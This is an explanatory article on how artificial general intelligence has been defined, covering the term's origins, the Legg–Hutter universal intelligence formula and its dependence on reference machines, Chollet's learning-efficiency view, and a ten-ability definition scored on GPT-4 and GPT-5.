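# What counts as artificial general intelligence: goal pursuit, text prediction and action in the real world

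## Where the term came from and what a definition has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with broad abilities, as opposed to one that does a single job such as playing chess. Most people who use the term also mean that the system can do roughly what a human mind can do, or more. Several companies say they are trying to build it, but there is no agreement on a more exact definition. Some researchers mean a machine that can pursue goals in many different surroundings. Others mean a machine that matches an educated adult on mental tests, or one that could do most paid work, and a few hold that the language models of 2023 already qualified. When Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

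### A new name for an old ambition

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could replace a human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations, from managing a mine to planning a battle. Such systems need not be conscious or resemble a brain. The word "general" mattered to the argument because Gubrud thought the need for people limited the scale of arms production, and a machine that could do only some of their jobs would not remove that limit.

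The term was coined again about five years later, this time by people who, unlike Gubrud, objected to how others did AI research. Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he and Cassio Pennachin, both AI researchers, were editing a book around 2002 provisionally titled "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people. He emailed friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years afterwards. "Strong AI" was already in use, but its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a needless insult to a program like the chess computer Deep Blue, and philosophers were using "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. The new term also recalled the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

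The book appeared in 2005 according to Goertzel and in 2007 according to a catalogue entry. In the opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the editors, Pennachin and Goertzel, complained that nearly the whole field was doing "narrow AI" (programs for one specialised area, such as medical diagnosis or driving), although its original aim had been general intelligence. They also disputed the usual defence of narrow work, that solutions to subproblems will eventually combine into general intelligence. They argued that the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system.

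Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* includes two accounts of the new term. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes it as an attempt to get back to the original goal of AI after Deep Blue and similar projects. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, calls it "a pejorative" that sorted researchers into those doing meaningful work and everyone else. She adds that many of the supposedly narrow goals, including game-playing, later helped the field advance. The accounts are compatible, since researchers used the term to rally support before anyone had agreed on what it meant. Wang and Goertzel accepted this lack of agreement in their introduction to a later collection on the field's foundations, and listed the precise definition of AGI among the things the field had yet to work out.

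### Chess and self-driving cars

One way to avoid defining general intelligence is to name a task so hard that only a general intelligence could do it, and wait for a machine to do it. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the record of this method in his 2013 article *What is AGI?*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

Chess proved a poor test of general intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. As late as 1976 the statistician I. J. Good thought a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of an ultra-intelligent machine. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could do nothing else until people reprogrammed it. Newell's group had partly foreseen this when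 they allowed that there might be a trick to chess, as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg. Such a trick would work extremely well and might be very simple, but it would not help explain how people think.

Muehlhauser imagines being an AI scientist in the 1960s and concludes that a car as capable as Google's driverless one would have looked like the arrival of AGI, because it acts on its own, at speed, in the uncertain conditions of the real world. But Google relied on what Muehlhauser calls "cheats". Before building the car, the company had mapped almost every road and parking lot in the country with high precision, so the car already stored much of the information that a human driver works out on the spot.

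Both signposts rested on the same inference, that because people need general intelligence to do a task, a machine that does it must have general intelligence too. The inference fails whenever the machine can do the task another way, and announcing a single task in advance gives engineers every reason to look for one. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), gives roughly a less charitable reading, that the field kept redrawing the boundary after each advance to keep humans separate from machines. That may be fair to some of the people involved, but with chess the field had good reason to move the boundary, since anyone could see what Deep Blue was unable to do.

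Adding more tasks does not straightforwardly fix the method. Muehlhauser considers a "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best narrow programs, which would be superhuman at a few things and terrible at most. But many individual humans also fit that profile. On this account, the bundle lacks the capacity to take on fairly arbitrary problems in fairly arbitrary settings and to transfer learning between domains. A list of scores on known tasks can fail to measure that capacity at all.

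Muehlhauser then set out four candidate tests in what looked like rising order of difficulty:

- hold a half-hour conversation, with sound and pictures, and fool half the judges into taking the program for a human;
- walk into an unfamiliar American house and make coffee;
- enrol at a university, take classes as humans do, and earn a degree;
- be able to automate economically important jobs, a proposal of the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson.

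Muehlhauser leaned towards the last, though he granted that it was a little unfair because no single person could pass the vocational exams for a long list of jobs. He expected to replace it within twenty years.

### Planning a conference and running one

One example can introduce the other terms the modern argument needs. Suppose someone asks an AI system to organise a conference for two hundred people next May. The system could write a plan with a budget, a shortlist of venues and a draft invitation. Or it could carry out the work itself, which would include writing to the venues, comparing quotes, paying a deposit, following up with speakers and finding another hall if the first one floods.

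A system that does the job is an *agent*, meaning that it receives observations and chooses actions that affect what happens next. Its *environment* is whatever it observes and acts on, here the mailboxes, the booking sites, the bank account and the people it deals with through them. For a chess program, the environment is the board and the opponent. The *goal* is the outcome the agent works towards, such as a conference that takes place on time and within budget. Pursuing a goal means choosing actions because of their expected effect on that outcome, and changing them when circumstances change. A program that sends the same ten emails in the same order, regardless of the replies, is not pursuing a goal in this sense, even if the conference goes well.

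A *policy* is the rule that takes the agent from what it has seen so far to what it does next. With $g$ for the goal, $o$ for observations and $a$ for actions, the action at step $t$ is

$$a_t = \pi(g, o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy. Nobody has to write this rule down. In a neural network it is implicit in the millions or billions of numbers that training has adjusted.

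Most of today's general-purpose systems have a *language model* at their core. Developers cut a huge body of text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and train a network to assign a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it. Each time, training nudges the network so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. This is next-token prediction. Multiplying the successive predictions gives a probability for a whole text:

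$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A program produces text by drawing a token according to these probabilities, appending it, and repeating the process. After "The keynote speaker will arrive on", a well-trained model assigns most of the probability to days and dates.

A model with only this training is a *text predictor*, or base model. When given the request for a conference, it continues the document. It may write a decent plan, or a second request if the text looks like a page from an events agency's inbox. *Post-training* is the further training that turns such a model into one that reliably answers. It often uses reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at a task, such as plans that reviewers prefer or bookings that go through in a simulated office.

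Even then the model only produces text. A *scaffold*, ordinary software that connects the model's output to tools, lets it book a hall. The model writes a line requesting a search for venues, and the scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then writes an email, and the scaffold sends it. This loop repeats, perhaps for weeks. The same model that wrote the plan can therefore also carry it out, so anyone who asks whether "it" is an AGI should say whether they mean the base model, the post-trained model, or the model together with its scaffold.

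### Four choices

Anyone who defines AGI has to decide how broad and how advanced the system's abilities must be, whether it must pursue goals by itself, and where to test it.

A definition of AGI cannot require complete breadth. Goertzel concedes that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, "artificial or natural". Each definition therefore covers a limited range. OpenAI's charter specifies "most economically valuable work", while Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use ten domains of human cognition, such as memory and perception. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter use the broadest range, summing a score over every environment that a computer could simulate. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished only "narrow" from "general" systems,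 without fixing how many tasks separate the two. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this two-way split and proposed five grades of generality, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

A system's level of ability is separate from its breadth. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas considers the first large language models general even though they were barely articulate. His reasoning, as Musser reports it, is that predicting the next word well takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and that a model with this knowledge can attempt an open-ended set of tasks nobody trained it for. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued on this basis in 2023 that AGI already existed. Most other definitions require a system to meet some human standard. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*,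 points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort.

Small differences in wording can shift forecasts by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the "full automation of labor". François Chollet avoids the comparison with humans by measuring how efficiently a system learns rather than how well it performs. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes his definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", roughly how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

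The requirement that a system pursue goals by itself contains two demands that are easily confused. A system told to organize a conference might work out how to do it, while a more independent system might decide that there should be a conference in the first place. Sarma and colleagues describe a family of definitions that require systems both to formulate complex goals and to pursue them. For their own purposes they prefer measurable task performance, and they note that a system could count as AGI on economic grounds while lacking the autonomous goal pursuit that worries safety researchers.

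A definition also has to settle where to test a system. Early ambitions were physical as well as mental. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. But robots still struggled with laundry and doorknobs long after computers had mastered difficult mathematics, and Mitchell says that common definitions then dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean the ability to do cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Morris and colleagues still count physical abilities as making a system more general, but do not require them for AGI. In the running example, writing the plan tests a system on text, making the bookings tests it on a computer, and putting out the chairs requires physical action.

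| Definition | Breadth | Level | Must it pursue goals itself? | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | Nearly any industrial or military work that needs human intelligence | Rivals or surpasses the human brain | Not stated | Includes physical operations |
| Pennachin and Goertzel | Many complex problems in many domains | Not fixed | Yes | Not fixed |
| Legg and Hutter | All computable environments, simpler ones weighted more | A score with no threshold | Yes, with goals given as rewards | Mathematically defined environments |
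| Chollet | A chosen scope of tasks | Efficiency at learning new skills | Not required | Unfamiliar puzzles on a computer |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Outperforms humans | "Highly autonomous" | Not stated |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Open-ended tasks put in language | Low: the models of 2023 pass | No | Mainly text |
| Morris and colleagues | A wide range of tasks, including learning new skills | Graded, from "emerging" to "superhuman" | No, autonomy has its own scale | Non-physical tasks |
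| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive domains | A well-educated adult | No | Psychological tests adapted for AI |

Aguilera Briones used several of these approaches to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on psychological testing or learning efficiency, and could not be settled under the economic definitions without evidence of machines replacing labour. The individual results deserve little weight, because one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the models have improved a great deal since. The disagreement among the results is harder to dismiss, because the definitions measure different things.

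These definitions can classify the same system differently. Imagine a system that writes excellent plans for the conference, or for anything else on request, but never sends an email. It easily meets Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard. It falls short of OpenAI's as long as a person has to carry out the plans. Legg and Hutter's measure gives it no score until someone connects its outputs to an environment, so that what it writes has consequences.

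## AGI as the ability to achieve goals in many environments

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats intelligence as a kind of work that very different mechanisms can do. Similarly, a rocket engine, an electric motor and the muscles of a hamster on a wheel all count as engines because each turns some other form of energy into motion. In one long tradition, the work of intelligence is achieving goals, and a system has *general* intelligence if it can achieve them in many different environments.

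Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote that book and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave reasons for this approach in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). He compared the Turing test to the rule that anything indistinguishable from a bird must be able to fly, which is true but doesn't help an engineer build an aeroplane. He compared an IQ test to a flying test standardised on pigeons. A test on one task, such as chess, treats every unplanned route to the goal as cheating, although in real life a creative shortcut is often intelligent. A definition based on achieving goals avoids all three problems and applies equally to an insect, a person and a computer.

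### How small a target the agent hits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a way to put a number on success. List all the outcomes that could have happened, rank them by the agent's preferences, and count how many are at least as good as the one that did happen. If there are $N$ possible outcomes and $n$ of them are at least that good, then

$$\text{optimization power} = \log_2 \frac{N}{n} \text{ bits}$$

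Suppose the conference from the earlier example could turn out in 1,024 ways and the agent brings about the fourth best. Four of the 1,024 outcomes, or one in 256, are at least that good, so the agent has exerted 8 bits of optimization. Each additional bit would halve the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved.

The economist Robin Hanson objected to measuring intelligence by bits of optimization power alone, because wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky therefore defined intelligence more narrowly, as "efficient cross-domain optimization". A summary of *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, his post from the same month, defines efficiency as optimization power divided by either the resources the system needed or the amount of earlier optimization that went into making it. Luke Muehlhauser used the first version in MIRI's *What is Intelligence?*,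 as "optimization power divided by resources used". If two agents are equally good at getting what they want, the one that needs far fewer resources seems more intelligent. Goertzel's similar definition, which Muehlhauser quotes in his MIRI article on AGI, is achieving complex goals in complex environments with limited computational resources.

Yudkowsky soon conceded that the division does not really work as arithmetic. If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, their ratios are equal. But the second mind has hit a target about a trillion times smaller with only twice the computation, and is probably much better designed. He allowed that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind outranks another if it does better with the same resources, but some pairs cannot be ranked.

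The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different problem. If the task is to write ten million bits so that no two neighbours differ, only two strings qualify (all ones and all zeros), so a success scores 9,999,999 bits. Yet a few lines of code can do it. Writing a pleasant song is much harder but scores fewer bits, because far more strings would qualify. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because people see the short program at once, and that a blind searcher would find it the harder of the two. That seems right, but it means the measure captures how rare a success is, not how hard it was to find.

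The term "cross-domain" in the goal-achievement definition excludes Muehlhauser's Kludge AI, the bundle of the best narrow programs, because the bundle need not handle anything outside its programs' specialities. Yet it might well pass a statistical test of general intelligence. Psychologists infer the *g* factor from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Muehlhauser points out that copies of the Kludge AI with more hardware would improve at many of their tasks at once, so their scores would correlate too.

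### Legg and Hutter's formula

The ideas above don't specify which goals and environments to include, or how to add up the results. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) supplied a formula that does. They started from ten definitions by psychologists and found that most described an individual who deals with an environment, succeeds at something there, and copes with situations that nobody could fully anticipate. They condensed these features into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition omits reasoning, planning and learning because Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities. An agent that lacked one of them would do worse in some environments and so score lower, and an agent with a useful capacity unknown in humans would get credit for it.

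In the formal version, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, a player can do better by keeping track of the results and changing the guess.

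The agent's success in an environment is the total reward it can expect. This requires a decision about timing. One agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 on every turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 on every turn. After 100 turns the first leads by 90 to 36, and after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter let each environment settle how much haste matters, by admitting only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The score is then

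$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi, \mu)$$

- $\pi$ is the agent's policy, which may assign probabilities to actions instead of picking one.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within the limit. Environments that involve chance are included.
- $V(\pi, \mu)$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
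- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular idealised computer, called the *reference machine*.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of program halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, but the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expected 58 would do badly in most environments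 where the simple rule holds, and Legg and Hutter want the score to reflect this.

Even good reasoning sometimes fails. In another of their examples, a man lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, handing over the note after every "yes". By the thirteenth note, any sensible person would say yes, but the man shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent person who missed the pattern might survive. The formula averages over many environments so that this kind of luck has little effect on the result.

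Complexity is also different from difficulty. An environment could be very complex and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It would be very easy, but its weight would be low because the weight depends only on complexity.

Legg and Hutter checked that the formula ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue does extremely well in one fairly complex environment and badly nearly everywhere else, so its score is very low. A crude learner that records which action has brought the highest reward after each observation, and usually repeats it, scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. A version that remembers two steps back does better. One that also looks two steps ahead does better still, since it will climb a playground slide for a larger reward later instead of resting at the bottom for a small one now. It is unclear where a human would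 rank. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score very high in complex environments, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described some years earlier:

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \Upsilon(\pi)$$

AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, giving simpler ones more weight. As observations come in, it drops the hypotheses they contradict and shifts weight towards those that predicted them well. Before each action, it considers every possible sequence of its own actions and the environment's responses, then picks the action with the highest expected reward across the remaining hypotheses. This design gives it a model of the world, but does not settle whether other general agents need one. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from the equations for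 AIXI, so AIXI's top ranking is not independent evidence that the measure is right.

### A predictor and a generalist

A toy case with three environments shows how the formula behaves. In the first, the agent earns reward only by predicting the next day's weather, which its actions cannot affect. In the second, it has to keep a room at a comfortable temperature, and in the third, it has to organise a conference in a simulated office. Although real descriptions would be much longer, assume the complexities are 1, 2 and 3, which gives weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

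A pure predictor forecasts the weather perfectly and achieves nothing in the other two. A generalist scores 0.6 in all three.

| Agent | Weather | Room | Conference | Total score | Total if weather and conference swap weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure predictor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

With the original weights, the two agents score almost the same, although the predictor is useless in two of the three environments. A generalist that scored 0.55 in each environment would total about 0.48 and rank below the predictor. How much the formula rewards breadth depends on the weights, and here one simple environment has more weight than the other two together.

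In the last column, the weather has a complexity of 3 and the conference a complexity of 1. The predictor's score falls to 0.125, while the generalist's stays at 0.525. The agents and environments are the same as before, and only the number of bits needed to describe each environment has changed. That number depends on the reference machine. On a machine with a built-in command for simulating an office, a short program is enough to describe the conference.

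Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine matters. Any universal computer can imitate any other by first running a translation program of fixed length, so changing machines can add at most a fixed number of bits to any complexity. Because this formula puts those bits in the exponent, even a constant that mathematicians would often treat as harmless can have a large effect. A difference of 2 bits changes a weight by a factor of 4, as in the toy case, and a difference of 20 changes it by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines used were simple.

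Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without some such restriction the effect can be as large as one likes. (A *universal prior* is a set of weights that gives every computable environment some weight.) For any fixed AIXI, they construct an environment in which its first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. A reference machine that puts nearly all the weight on this environment gives AIXI a score near 0, while other agents score near 1. Another choice of machine gives the policy of doing nothing a score close to the maximum. The generalist in the toy case was unaffected by the swap only because it did equally well in every environment. No real agent can do that, since for each one there is some environment that gives low reward for exactly what it does.

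The choice also affects AIXI's behaviour, because AIXI uses the same kind of weights as its starting beliefs. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic" prior, built around any computable policy, such as doing nothing. It puts heavy weight on a world that looks normal while the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward again once the agent deviates. An AIXI with this prior follows the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. It never discovers that its belief is false, because it would have to deviate to test it. In a game of predicting bits, such an agent could stick to a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing. Jan Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

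These machines are contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory test for a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to identify the simplest machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. Requiring short translation programs would still allow some contrived machines. If the "tiny reward" is 0.001, the dogmatic machine needs at most ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs, and the translation in the other direction is also fairly short when the policy is simple.

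Another reply is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the point that a bad prior can stop AIXI from ever converging on the best actions, and notes that Thompson sampling eases the problem. An agent using this method picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. But exploration can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent that provably approaches the best possible average performance, but only by trying things that it calculates are very likely to be disastrous. An agent can even meet that standard by falling into a trap, because no better action is available once it is there. Although exploration improves the agent, the score still depends on the reference machine as much as before.

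The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) reject the preference for simplicity altogether. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, they welcome the idea of judging decisions across many environments, but know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. They note that the usual arguments for simplicity in machine learning concern how much computation is needed and how well predictions carry over to new data. They would start from a list of possible states of the world and first discard any action that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

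Over all computable environments, though, that first step rules out no policies. Leike and Hutter proved that no policy there, not even doing nothing, is dominated by another, because for every policy one can construct an environment that rewards it and penalizes the others. Ranking agents therefore requires giving some environments more weight or leaving some out.

In practice, the weighting is a decision about which environments matter. Muehlhauser suggests making that decision openly, by favouring the goals and environments that people care about. For example, an AI's ability to do science would count for more than its ability to paint abstract art, and its performance in the solar system would count for more than its performance inside a black hole. The measure would no longer be universal, because it would depend on human interests, but it would still treat intelligence as the ability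 to achieve goals across many environments. The results about reference machines do not undermine that idea.

### Testing an ideal that no computer can calculate

No program can find the shortest description of every environment, so nobody can calculate $K$, or the score, exactly. Legg and Hutter compare their definition to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is a sequence with no pattern a computer could use to compress it. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern either, so statisticians run many tests and accept that a sequence with a pattern may pass. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, anyone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. On this view, researchers should improve the tests without changing the definition to fit them.

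A practical test could generate environments at random, run the agent in each, and weight the results by program length. It could also replace $K$ with Leonid Levin's computable measure, which counts a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test already used this measure for letter series. The series a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g) has a complexity of 12. But the C-Test only tests prediction, like the weather environment in the toy case, and Legg and Hutter object that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". Legg and Veness (2011) attempted the harder task of approximating the full score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

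Incomputability seems a less serious problem than the choice of reference machine. A test can approximate a measure that nobody can compute, but someone must first choose the reference machine, because different machines define different measures.

### Goals as rewards

Legg and Hutter's formula represents goals through rewards instead of a separate symbol. They wanted to test agents that might not understand language, so they used rewards, as animal trainers do when teaching a dog a trick. The agent's only aim is to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it. Almost any game or problem fits this scheme. One drawback, also found in animal research, is that a low score may mean either that the agent could not do the task or that it never worked out what the task was.

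A deeper objection is that rewards do not come from the outside world. In people, the brain produces pain and pleasure by interpreting what is happening. Legg and Hutter accept this, and say that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent. They keep this system out of the agent's control because an agent that could set its own rewards would give itself the maximum, which they liken to taking drugs. For scoring, they find it enough to treat the goal system as part of the environment.

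Scoring an agent by its reward works as long as the agent wants the reward. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* distinguishes prediction from steering. Skilled minds converge in their predictions because there is only one reality to predict, but two equally skilled minds may steer toward opposite outcomes, as opposing generals do. Legg and Hutter's formula would give a low score to a very capable agent that pursued something other than the tester's reward. Yudkowsky's measure would give that agent full credit, because the measure ranks outcomes by the agent's own preferences.

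The drawback is that someone has to work out what those preferences are. Yudkowsky's rule is to attribute a goal only if doing so predicts what will happen better than a simpler description would. Saying that a coin wants to land heads adds nothing to saying that it always lands heads. Attributing a goal to a chess program does help, because an observer who cannot foresee its moves can still predict that it will win. Rewards give a cleaner test, but inferred preferences are more informative about a system whose aims the tester did not choose.

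### Skill that training data can buy

François Chollet objects to both approaches because they measure how well a system performs. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that a system with unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited experience can become highly skilled at any number of tasks while hardly generalising at all. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, describe this as performance that developers have "bought" with data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which also takes into account how far new tasks differ from old ones. If two systems begin with similar knowledge and have similar experience, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

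Legg and Hutter have a partial answer. Their score does depend on how quickly an agent learns from data, because a slow learner misses rewards while it is learning. They don't count computing resources, because they think a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not be *more* intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. They would also count a gigantic table of precomputed answers as intelligent if it worked in a wide range of environments. Leike and Hutter showed that such a table could in principle get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing what AIXI would do for a long enough initial period.

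Chollet wants to exclude systems like the table, which has all its skill built in and never learns anything. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't lower the table's score for that. Yudkowsky's definition can, at least in the version that divides by the optimization that went into building the system, which makes it similar to Chollet's. A weakness of both definitions is that it is hard to say how much knowledge or prior optimization a trained system contains.

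*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) argues that measuring efficiency has practical benefits, because it shifts attention from results to the learning process and removes the advantage of large companies that can afford the most data. Chollet's own test, ARC-AGI, uses puzzles that people find easy and that are meant to resist memorisation. Aguilera Briones warns that a test built on one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it.

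That doubt seems justified, because the two kinds of measure capture different things. Suppose one system learned to organise conferences from ten million simulated bookings and another learned from fifty. If both now do the job equally well, a client has no reason to prefer either, and both can do the same good or harm with a budget and an email account. But if the host city introduces a permit that neither has seen before, the second system will probably work out what to do after a few attempts, while the first may need another large batch of training. Performance on familiar tasks would not have revealed this difference, so a test of general goal achievement has to include environments that the system's developers could not prepare it for.

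## AGI as matching human abilities or human work

To test how well a system achieves goals in general, someone has to choose which environments count. Comparing machines with people makes that choice easier, because most people would accept an adult human as an example of general intelligence. Some definitions compare the mental abilities of people and machines, and others compare the work they can do. Someone hiring a conference organiser could likewise give candidates an aptitude test or check whether they can do the job.

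### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition of the first kind. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and specifies a long list of tasks for checking whether a system meets this standard.

The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over decades. They gave people many tests and looked for scores that tend to rise and fall together, which suggests the tests draw on the same underlying ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory as having general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Kevin McGrew, who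 combined the earlier models into this one, co-wrote the AGI definition with 32 others.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten broad abilities and gave each one 10% of the total. A score of 100% means AGI. They graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8% | 9% |
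| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra or calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what you discussed with someone yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
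| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Thirteen of the 30 points GPT-5 gained came from mathematics and reasoning. Another 10 came from images and sound, where GPT-4 had scored zero.

Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Developers could partly hide this weakness by giving a model a very long *context window*, the amount of text it can take in at once, and having it reread everything relevant each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They think this one comes to require a lot of computation and eventually fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

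These results are from 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* announced a dashboard that tracks the industry's progress by this definition, but gave no score.

One co-author, Adam Khoja, did make a forecast. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) judged that ordinary engineering could probably recover nearly all of the missing points. The exception was memory storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough, perhaps about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja put the chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in these numbers.

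Planning is a small part of reasoning and is worth one point out of the hundred. In the sample problem, a traveller has 14 days for London, Bucharest and Reykjavik, can take only certain direct flights, and must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. GPT-5 got the point, but a system that could not plan at all could still score 99%. The puzzle is also much easier than planning a real trip, because all the facts are given and nothing changes after the traveller sets off. A card-sorting game, also worth one point, is probably the closest the examination comes to testing whether a system can change course as circumstances change. The player has to infer a hidden rule from feedback on each guess, and GPT-5 scored zero.

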